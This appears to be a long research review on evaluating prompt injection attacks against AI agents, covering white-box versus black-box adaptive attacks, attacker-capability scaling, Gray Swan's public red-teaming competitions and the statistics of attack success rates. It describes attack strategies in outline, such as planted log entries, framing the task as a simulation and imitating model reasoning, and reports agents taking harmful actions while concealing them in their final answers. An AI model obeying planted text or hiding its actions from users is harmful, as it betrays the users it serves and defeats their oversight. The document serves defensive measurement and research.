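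Later tests suggest that this kind of restriction does help. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack limited to a small number of queries. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every scripted attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, while some of the defences built into the system around the model still gave protection. Progent, a defence of that type, enforces its rules with ordinary code, though a language model writes them. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers aimed adaptive attacks at the rule-writing model and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Because the developers were testing their own defence, this is weaker evidence than an outsider's failure to break it would be.

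### Does reading the model's parameters help?

Nasr and colleagues hardly used the gradient method, which they consider unreliable on text. Hofer and colleagues compared it directly with a search that needs only black-box access. In each of AgentDojo's four environments, they paired each of five ordinary tasks with each of four attacker goals, giving 80 pairs in total. For each pair, they ran each method from scratch four times and tried every resulting text on the agent six times, because both the search and the agent can vary between runs. This gave 24 trials per pair, or 1,920 for each combination of method and target.

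The white-box method, GCG, repeatedly swaps tokens in a short string, using the target's gradients to choose promising swaps. The resulting string is usually gibberish. In the black-box method, TAP, one language model writes attacks in ordinary language, a second scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the highest-scoring attempts.

The researchers ran each method twice, once with a text written for each known task and once with a single reusable text that the attacker prepared using 18 sample pairs.

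| Method | Model writing the attack | Target | Success, task known | Success, one reusable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | None | Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP (black-box) | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| TAP (black-box) | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP (black-box) | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| TAP (black-box) | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, the black-box search succeeded about twice as often as the gradient method on Qwen3-4B. It was also faster. When the task was known, the black-box search averaged about 0.6 hours per run and the gradient method about 1.5. For a reusable text, the averages were about 2.4 and 21.9 hours.

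To test whether the gradients helped, Hofer and colleagues reran GCG in two of the environments with random swaps instead of calculated ones. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the original about 25%. The random version still tested its candidates on the model and kept the best, and this trial and error seems to account for most of the method's success. The researchers think the loss changes too erratically from swap to swap for gradients to help, so a swap that looks good in the calculation often doesn't improve the attack.

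White-box access may still help an attacker. Someone who can read a model's parameters can also run TAP on it, so the access can't make an attack weaker. The direct comparison covers only one small model, because the researchers couldn't run TAP against Gemma3-4B, their other open-weight target. Gradient methods have also worked elsewhere. Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used them to get past eight agent defences more than half the time (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*), although they tested on InjecAgent, where the agent has much less to do.

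The table's comparison of TAP with GCG is also confounded, because a model far more capable than the target wrote TAP's attacks and GCG had no such help. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, TAP's reusable text succeeded only 10.7% of the time, less than half as often as GCG's. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on how capable a model the black-box attacker can use to write attacks.

The results support the view that keeping a model's parameters secret gives little protection if attackers can query the model and have a capable model to write the attacks. Secrecy alone can't explain the low success rates against GPT-5, because the same black-box method did so well on Qwen3-4B. Hofer and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often asked the user a clarifying question where Qwen3-4B would have acted, and nobody answers such questions in an automated test. The 5% figure for GPT-5 is also incomplete,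 since the reusable texts worked at least once on 30% of the pairs.

### Attacker ability and budget

An adaptive attack's success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the target. Hofer and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attack writer multiplied the success rate on a known task by 1.2 when the target was Qwen3-4B and by 1.6 when it was GPT-5. For reusable texts, the factors were about 4 and 12. Finding one text that works in many situations is harder, so the writer's ability matters more.

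A low success rate can also come partly from the attacking model's refusals, because many models have been trained not to write attacks. In an early version of the experiment, GPT-5-mini's final output was empty or a refusal in about 47% of the unsuccessful searches. Sometimes it wrote an attack that warned the target it was an attack. The researchers reduced the share of empty outputs and refusals to about 23% by changing the instructions and the scoring.

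The most recent measurements show that ability has an even larger effect. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of a model work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best results, with up to 320 tries in total. The test has 100 scenarios, and the table shows how often attackers succeeded within the first 150 tries.

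| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Google DeepMind's researchers found no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, so testing with Flash alone would have made Argon appear fully resistant. When Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within the full budget. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon succeeded in 66% of scenarios within 150 tries and 90% within the full budget.

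An attacker can gain more from experience of earlier attacks than from extra tries. Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stock of known strategies and succeeded in 65% of scenarios. When it could save what worked in one scenario and use it in the next, it succeeded in 95%. A real attacker would presumably remember what worked, so an evaluation that starts every scenario afresh misses this advantage.

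These rates are high partly because of the set-up. The attacker's goal was always a harmless, irrelevant tool call, chosen to test whether the model obeys planted text at all, so a model couldn't protect itself by recognising that an action was dangerous. Google's safeguards outside the model were also switched off. A separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios kept those safeguards on, used GLM-5.3 as the attacker and allowed only 25 tries. The same kind of swarm broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of the scenarios, and the only openly available adaptive attacker the researchers could find broke it in 2. Most developers of strong attackers keep them private for fear of misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the most demanding tests.

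Some laboratories train a model specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training its recent production models. In the same study, an attacker without this training succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each response than when it made the same number of independent tries, and the gap grew with the number of queries. On the hardest of ten data theft tasks, GPT-5.5 stalled as an attacker while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in one set of scenarios, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker of equal skill might do better.

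*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a general knowledge test. This suggests that a jailbreak's success depends on the capability gap between the two models. Prompt injection may not follow the same pattern, and Kimi K3's results show that capable models can still be easy targets. But the Argon results fit the pattern, and they imply that a robustness figure goes out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the target hasn't changed.

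### Attackers who know less and try less

One objection to the worst-case standard is that few attackers resemble the one it assumes. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker", assuming access to information that outsiders seldom have. Damianakis and Psounis concede the same about their own tests. A real attacker rarely knows the details of the system and risks getting caught with every failed attempt.

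Little is known about prompt injection attacks on the open web. SecurityWeek reports that Google researchers scanned web pages for planted instructions and found nothing particularly sophisticated, and no sign that attackers were using methods from the research at scale. But they counted 32% more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. Their scan left out social media and couldn't have covered private email, where a careful attacker with a particular victim in mind would be more likely to work.

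MELON depends on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about, but keeping it secret helped only a little when Nasr and colleagues attacked it. On Llama-3.3 70B, their search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Attackers can also easily learn how a defence works when its code is public. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, researchers gave the code of three defences to ordinary AI coding assistants, which worked out the defences' hidden assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. One of the three was DRIFT, which had let through under 1% of the scripted attacks in AgentDyn.

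An attacker also does not always need to know what the user will ask. Hofer and colleagues' reusable texts did as well on average as those written for a known task. On Qwen3-4B, they were only slightly less successful even in the travel environment, which the attacker had never seen during preparation. But on GPT-5 their success there fell to zero, so preparing on something close to the real task does seem to matter against a stronger model.

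A limit on tries protects only some systems. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 14 tries to find a working text against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, counting only the cases where it found one. Few monitoring systems would reliably stop an attacker within so few tries. The strongest attacker's 150 tries against Gemini 4 Argon mostly failed, so a strict limit would give real protection there.

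The limit also applies only to attempts on the victim's own system. In the mail case, an attacker could sign up for the same assistant, fill a mailbox with invented messages, practise there for a month and then send the victim one email. Wallace and colleagues did something similar with an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and practised on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Practice is harder when the attacker can't buy or copy the system, as with a company's internal agent. Practice also gives less useful feedback than many studies assume. For example, the search by Nasr and colleagues had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a customer normally can't see.

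A worst-case rate therefore doesn't measure the chance that a given user will fall victim, but it is the right test of a claim that a defence is secure. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image classifiers, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested each defence under the conditions its developers had said it could withstand. By that rule, if a developer explicitly claims protection only against strangers with a few blind tries, the test should match that claim. Damianakis and Psounis recommend publishing the success rate at each number of attempts, so that readers concerned about different attackers can use the same results. When Argon attacked itself, the two published success rates were 13% at 150 tries and 34% at 320, and the rate may still have been rising when the tries ran out.

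## Public competitions with human attackers

A public competition replaces the automated attacker with hundreds of people competing for prize money. The organiser sets up simulated agents, lets anyone who registers attack them, and records every attempt. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends competitions because models increasingly resist known attacks. People can invent new ones, and in Nasr and colleagues' comparison they succeeded in scenarios where an automated search failed. However, the organiser doesn't control who attacks, how skilled they are or which targets they pick.

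### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models. The sponsors of the $171,800 in prizes included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results, describes 44 scenarios, each with an agent, its simulated tools and a behaviour that would break the agent's rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant tried to get another patient's records.

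In that scenario the participant was the user, so the attack was direct. Other scenarios tested indirect injection. In one, a planted log entry got the agent to give every user of a machine access to all its files.

Under the competition rules set out in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, participants scored only once for each behaviour on each model, which gave them a reason to move on to combinations they hadn't yet broken. The rules also banned automated tools. AI judges gave instant verdicts, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals.

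Participants succeeded about 62,000 times and together broke every model on every behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) reports success rates per attempt from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Despite these low rates, the top five participants, given enough time, each broke 924 of the 968 combinations of model and behaviour, so Gray Swan had to rank them by speed.

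Indirect attacks, which use planted text, succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks 5.7%. Neither figure is comparable with the per-model rates. The same table gives an overall average of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, so the table presumably uses a smaller denominator. Indirect attacks were probably easier, but the size of the difference is unclear because the two types of attack had different target behaviours.

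More capable models weren't reliably safer. Attacks succeeded slightly more often on GPT-4.5 than on the much smaller GPT-4o (2.6% versus 2.4%), and o3-mini did no better with more reasoning (4.8%) than with less (4.2%). Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attempt succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough for nearly all of them on most models.

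### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A later Gray Swan competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, dropped direct attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first round, which ran for three weeks in late 2025.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
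| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Success rate per attempt, by model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and home automation. Another 15 involved coding agents working in software repositories, and eight involved computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. The main results exclude four of the 41 scenarios, which were part of a pilot.

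Each scenario starts partway through a conversation. In one, the user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email that the assistant has just fetched. The participant tries to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The harmful action always resembles the agent's ordinary work. This probably raised the attack success rates, since attacks in StakeBench succeeded far more often when their goals were close to the user's request than when they were unrelated to it.

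Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and participants attacked it successfully in all 37 scenarios of the main competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, with successful attacks in 13 of the 37 scenarios. The smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. The Claude and GPT families did notably better than the other models, including Meta SecAlign, the model trained specifically to resist injection.

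Dziemian and colleagues compared these attack success rates with the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. They found only a weak negative correlation, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 13 models (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2. The researchers think a model's family and training affect its vulnerability more than its general ability does.

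Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Not every model followed this order. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2% in computer use, nearly double its rate with tools, and Claude Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable in computer use, at 1.1%. The researchers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding tools, whereas language models generated some of the tool results in the tool-calling scenarios. They suspect that coding agents had the lowest rate because these transcripts resemble the models' safety training. If so, the tool-calling rates may partly reflect how artificial those scenarios were.

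### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action the attacker wanted and its final answer gave no sign of the attack. In one shopping scenario, the user asks the agent to post a five-star review, and a successful attack makes it post a one-star review and tell the user that it posted five stars. Code checked the action in most scenarios. An LLM judge scored the answer, and the score had to pass a set threshold. In the other seven scenarios, only the action counted.

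Dziemian and colleagues added this condition because users tend to read little beyond the final answer. Most agent products offer a log of every tool call, but the logs are long and hard to follow. In the mail case, a user who sees only a normal summary has no reason to change a password or phone the bank.

The condition lowers the measured rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5's answer passed in only 23.7% of such cases, so its 0.5% rate leaves out about three-quarters of its harmful actions. Without the condition, its rate would be around 2%.

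Whether to count those missing cases depends on what the reader wants to know. A user who is told that the assistant changed a calendar entry can change it back, but telling the user about a budget sent to a stranger doesn't undo the leak. The Arena's figure is the right one for undetected attacks, but it understates how often agents do something harmful.

A passing answer doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anybody. The agent may have mistaken the planted text for a legitimate instruction and left the action out of a short summary, or the attacker may have told it what to write. Models that were better at resisting the action didn't always reveal it more often. Among the Claude models, the more resistant ones produced fewer passing answers, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite produced more than the less resistant Nova 1 Premier (37.8% against 33.2%).

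### Who attacked, and under what conditions

Participants could attack any model and switch at any time. To keep them from favouring well-known models, the organisers gave the models random names, different for each participant, and preselected the one whose name came first alphabetically. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. They conclude that the differences between models reflect the models themselves.

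But the number of attackers doesn't show how skilled they were. The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, account for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. If several of the best attackers focused on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its attack success rate would rise even if the number of attackers stayed the same. A single person could also affect the results for many models. One participant succeeded 63 times, across 21 scenarios and nine models, with small variations on a template that presents the situation to the agent as a simulation.

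The results are less certain than the number of attempts suggests, because a few dozen people made most of the attempts and often reused their own texts. The paper gives the tool-calling rate as 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow presumably depends on treating every attempt as independent, and another 464 people could easily produce a rate outside it. With different participants, the large gaps, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably remain, but models whose rates differ by half a point might change order.

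To be fair to models without thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, the organisers also switched it off on ten of the 13 models. They left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It's unclear which models this favoured. Kimi K2 resisted slightly better with thinking on when the researchers replayed attacks afterwards, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had it on, did worst of all the models. In the earlier Challenge, thinking had lowered the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 1.6% to 1.5%. The participants' most successful strategy in the Arena was to imitate a model's reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues don't know whether this works as well on models that are actually reasoning.

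Some developers filter the traffic to their models by default, but they also turned these filters off for the competition at the organisers' request. The results therefore apply to the models without filters, whereas a customer might get a model with one.

Each participant controlled one piece of text in one place, and the agent had a single turn to respond, in which it could call several tools. The participant could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, including its arguments. An outsider attacking a real mailbox would have to guess most of this. The planted text had already reached the agent, so no attack failed because the agent never opened the email.

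### Is the rate an upper bound?

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because real attackers usually know less. The same people, making the same number of attempts, would almost certainly have succeeded less often if they had not seen the conversation.

A skilled attacker who already has an attack text that works should beat this rate. The rate is an average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners and the failures of experts who were still looking for something that worked. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for the same model on another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of very strong attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

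The Arena's data also suggest that effort matters. On every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and never levelled off. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that more effort always produced more successes. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

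The count of successes can rise without participants finding new weaknesses, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates. A text that worked once could count again after a change of a single word. The 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 average about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, that should have been enough to break around 30 of the 37 scenarios, but participants broke only 13. Part of the shortfall may come from attempts being concentrated in a few popular scenarios. Still, persistence seems to have worked in some scenarios and achieved nothing in others. A curve showing how many scenarios had been broken after each attempt would be more informative than one showing total successes.

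The Arena's rates are an upper bound only for attackers of similar skill who know less. A determined attacker could exceed them, and because of the concealment condition, the rate of harmful actions could also be higher.

Even a competition that nobody wins can't establish an upper limit on the success rate of attacks. Willison (2026) discussed an informal public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.05%. But they were only the attacks those participants thought to try, and Willison points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against using a model where an attack could do irreversible damage.

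### Later rounds

The 0.5% and 8.5% figures are for models from late 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and current models, and it has kept up that pace. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The scenarios in these rounds focus on harm that is hard to undo, such as leaked private data, deleted files and unintended payments. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest against agent software that companies use, which should address one of the first round's main limitations.

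Attacks from old rounds quickly become less useful. According to TechFeed, recent Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in the benchmark built from the 2025 Challenge, so a newer benchmark has already replaced it.

### Who gets to see the attacks

Dziemian and colleagues published the Arena's scenarios and judging software, so anyone can attack a model under the same conditions. They withheld nearly all of the attacks from the public. UK AISI and CAISI receive all the attacks, and each participating developer receives those on its own models and on open-weight ones. The public gets 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. Outsiders can also ask Gray Swan to run its full set of 2,679 selected attacks.

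Only 95 of the attacks are public, partly because the others might work on products that people are using. The 95 don't threaten any closed model. Dziemian also wants to keep the benchmark useful, since developers could train on published attacks. Li and colleagues suspect this has happened with AgentDojo's standard template.

The restriction makes the results much harder to check. Without the attacks and the agents' responses, outsiders can't tell whether the LLM judge was right about a hidden attack, how many of the 8,648 successes are near copies of each other, or how the ranking would change under a different definition of success. The restriction also makes new defences harder to test. The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successes, and the organisers chose them because they fail against closed models, so stopping all of them is only weak evidence that a defence works.

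Developers can train on the attacks that beat their own models, which benefits users and is one reason developers sponsor these events. After the 2025 Challenge, the sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks. Such training makes rounds harder to compare, because a lower attack success rate in the next round may partly reflect training on the techniques of the few dozen people who do most of the attacking. Seven of the 22 models in the 2025 Challenge also stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so the public can't track those models' progress.

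Abdelnabi and colleagues, by contrast, published the attacks from LLMail-Inject for anyone to download, so other researchers can replay them on a new model, as the organisers did with Meta SecAlign. Publishing them probably carried less risk in this case because participants attacked only Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which was among the most capable models at the time (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge*, 2025).

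Independent checks matter more than usual for the Arena because Anthropic and Gray Swan have a stake in the results. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models performed best. Gray Swan ran the competition, wrote the paper and sells protection against such attacks. The random names and the code that checked the agents' actions make deliberate favouritism unlikely, and nothing in the results suggests it. But the choice of scenarios, the decision to turn thinking off for some models and the judge's criteria could favour one developer by accident. UK AISI and CAISI have the data to test for this, although both helped with the study.

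## What an attack success rate counts

Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2% of their 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attempt each time a participant tried a text on a model, and a submission only when the participant sent the result to the judges. Participants could read the model's response and revise their text as often as they liked before submitting.

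Both figures are correct. The lower one measures how often an attempt led to a confirmed success, counting every abandoned draft as a failure. The higher one measures how often participants were right when they thought an attack might have worked, so it depends partly on how cautious they were. Someone who submits only near-certain successes will have a high rate without being a better attacker. The same difference in denominators may explain why the average published for the earlier Agent Red Teaming Challenge was so much higher than its rate of successes per attempt.

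A third measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude per attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable by scenario. The share of scenarios broken also depends on the number of attempts, and Gemini received about 60% more than Claude.

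### The quantity behind the rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among patients outside the trial. That probability depends on three choices. The success criterion defines what the system must do for an attack to count as successful. The distribution of goals covers what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what resources they have and how many tries they get.

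Comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if both estimate the same kind of probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each test must also measure its probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. They found that some well-known attack studies make flawed comparisons, similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

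Their examples are all jailbreaks. One study of Llama 2 13B reported 89% success for a method that varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, the gradient method that Hofer and colleagues later adapted to agents. The study generated 392 responses to each harmful request for the first method and kept the one an automated scorer rated highest, but generated only one response per request for GCG. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the gap is weak evidence that the first method is better.

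Chouldechova and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak method. They gave it each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times, with the randomness of its responses set high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, with a similar judge.

The requests can also make a measurement invalid. Ten of the 160 requests concerned political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. The researchers found that complying with only one of them would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe. A judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on another can also create a gap in success rates where no real difference exists.

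The framework also applies to agents, where more things can vary. The goals in an injection test include the user's tasks as well as the attacker's aims. The conditions include the agent software, any filters and whether the agent has already fetched the planted text. In the mail case, one test might count a success when the assistant calls the mail tool, while another might also require that the budget arrives and the user's summary looks normal.

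For example, Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate in the Arena and the 4.7% that The Decoder reports for a single very strong attack are estimates of different probabilities. They don't conflict, and neither shows that the model became safer or more vulnerable.

An attack success rate can depend more on the attack than on anything else in the set-up. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025, when the agency was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The tests used an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's workspace environment. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that the agency and the UK AI Security Institute developed for this model succeeded 81%. They wrote the new attacks using some of the user tasks and measured them on the others. Measuring on the same tasks would have overstated the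 attacks' success rate.

Comparing rates for different kinds of harm also requires care because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, test designers rarely make the goals in each category equally difficult. The Arena's rate was lower for coding agents than for tool-calling agents, but this could be partly because the goals for coding agents were harder. The comparison would be sounder if test designers drew each category's goals from real attacks, in proportion to how often those attacks occur.

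If the aim is only to find out whether an attack is possible, one confirmed success is enough, whatever the denominator.

### Success within several attempts

Suppose a test has n scenarios, and a single attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability p_i. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p_i)^k. The expected share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once in k attempts is the average over scenarios:

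success within k attempts = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

An average attack success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across scenarios, which affects how likely an attack is to work in any one of them. For example, two agents each tested on 100 scenarios could both have an average rate of 1%. An attack on the first might have a 1% chance of working in every scenario, while an attack on the second always works in one scenario and never in the other 99.

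| | One attempt | At least one of 100 succeeds | All 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance in every scenario | 1% | 63% | Almost 0% |
| Certain in one scenario, impossible in the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A persistent attacker would prefer to target the first agent. The last column counts a case only if every attempt succeeds, a stricter rule taken from *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks. By that rule the second agent is more vulnerable, and an attacker who has only one attempt and needs to be sure it will work would target that agent.

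For a given average success rate, an attack is most likely to succeed within k attempts when every scenario is equally vulnerable. Using the average rate in the formula for every scenario therefore gives an upper bound, and real results fall below it, sometimes far below.

CAISI chose five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25 attempts. The table compares these rates with results for Claude Opus 4.5 and with figures VentureBeat reports for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

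| Test | One attempt | Several attempts | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attacker goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

In each test, some cases must have been much harder to break than the average. CAISI found large differences in success rate between its five goals, and argues that the average also doesn't reflect how much harm each one would do. The ransom attack is far more serious than the harmless email, but both count equally towards the 57%.

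Attacks with similar success rates can differ in whether their successes are concentrated on a few tasks or spread across many. Hofer and colleagues found this on GPT-5, where their attacks for a known task and their reusable attacks both had success rates just under 5%. Within four attempts, each a new search whose resulting text was tested six times, the attacks for a known task broke about 14% of the task pairs and the reusable attacks broke 30%. The reusable attacks were less reliable on the individual pairs they broke.

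More randomness in the model can have a similar effect. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised Llama 2's randomness setting, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings. But many requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance of success, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose.

Testing each scenario hundreds of times is expensive, so researchers sometimes extrapolate from a few attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), also about jailbreaks, assumes that the probabilities p_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Researchers fit the parameters to a small number of attempts per case. Under this assumption, success within N attempts is

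1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The extrapolation can go wrong, as the Claude Opus 4.5 figures show. A curve that fits the results for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% after 100, when the actual result was 63%. The likely reason is that the attacks almost never break some of the scenarios. Ten attempts are too few to tell these apart from scenarios that break occasionally. An attack with a 5% chance of working, for instance, fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

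Both formulas also assume that the attempts don't affect each other. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formulas predict, while one who keeps sending the same text to an agent that behaves almost identically each time will do worse. In the mail case, the user might notice the first strange email and disconnect the assistant.

The attacker's plan determines which figure is more useful. Someone who targets one company and can keep sending emails cares about success within k attempts. The rate per attempt matters more to someone who plants text on a popular web page, because each agent that reads the page is a separate attempt. At a rate of 0.5% per attempt, 10,000 visits by agents would produce about 50 hijacked agents.

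### Repeating the same run

An agent can resist an injected text once and obey it the next time. The Arena's organisers judged each attack only once per model because there were too many to repeat. They later reran a selection of the successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on. Many failed the second time, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

This doesn't mean the Arena's rates are twice as high as they should be, because some of the failed attempts, which the organisers didn't rerun, would also have succeeded on another run. A single run per attempt gives a fair estimate of the average success rate, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular text works. Dziemian and colleagues say they would prefer several runs of each attack.

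Repeat runs can also show how much a benchmark's overall attack success rate depends on chance. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents such as Claude Code, ran 60 of its 155 cases two more times, and the overall rate stayed fairly stable. This suggests that randomness in the agent had little effect on the rate, but all three runs used the same cases, and the rate on 60 different ones could be quite different.

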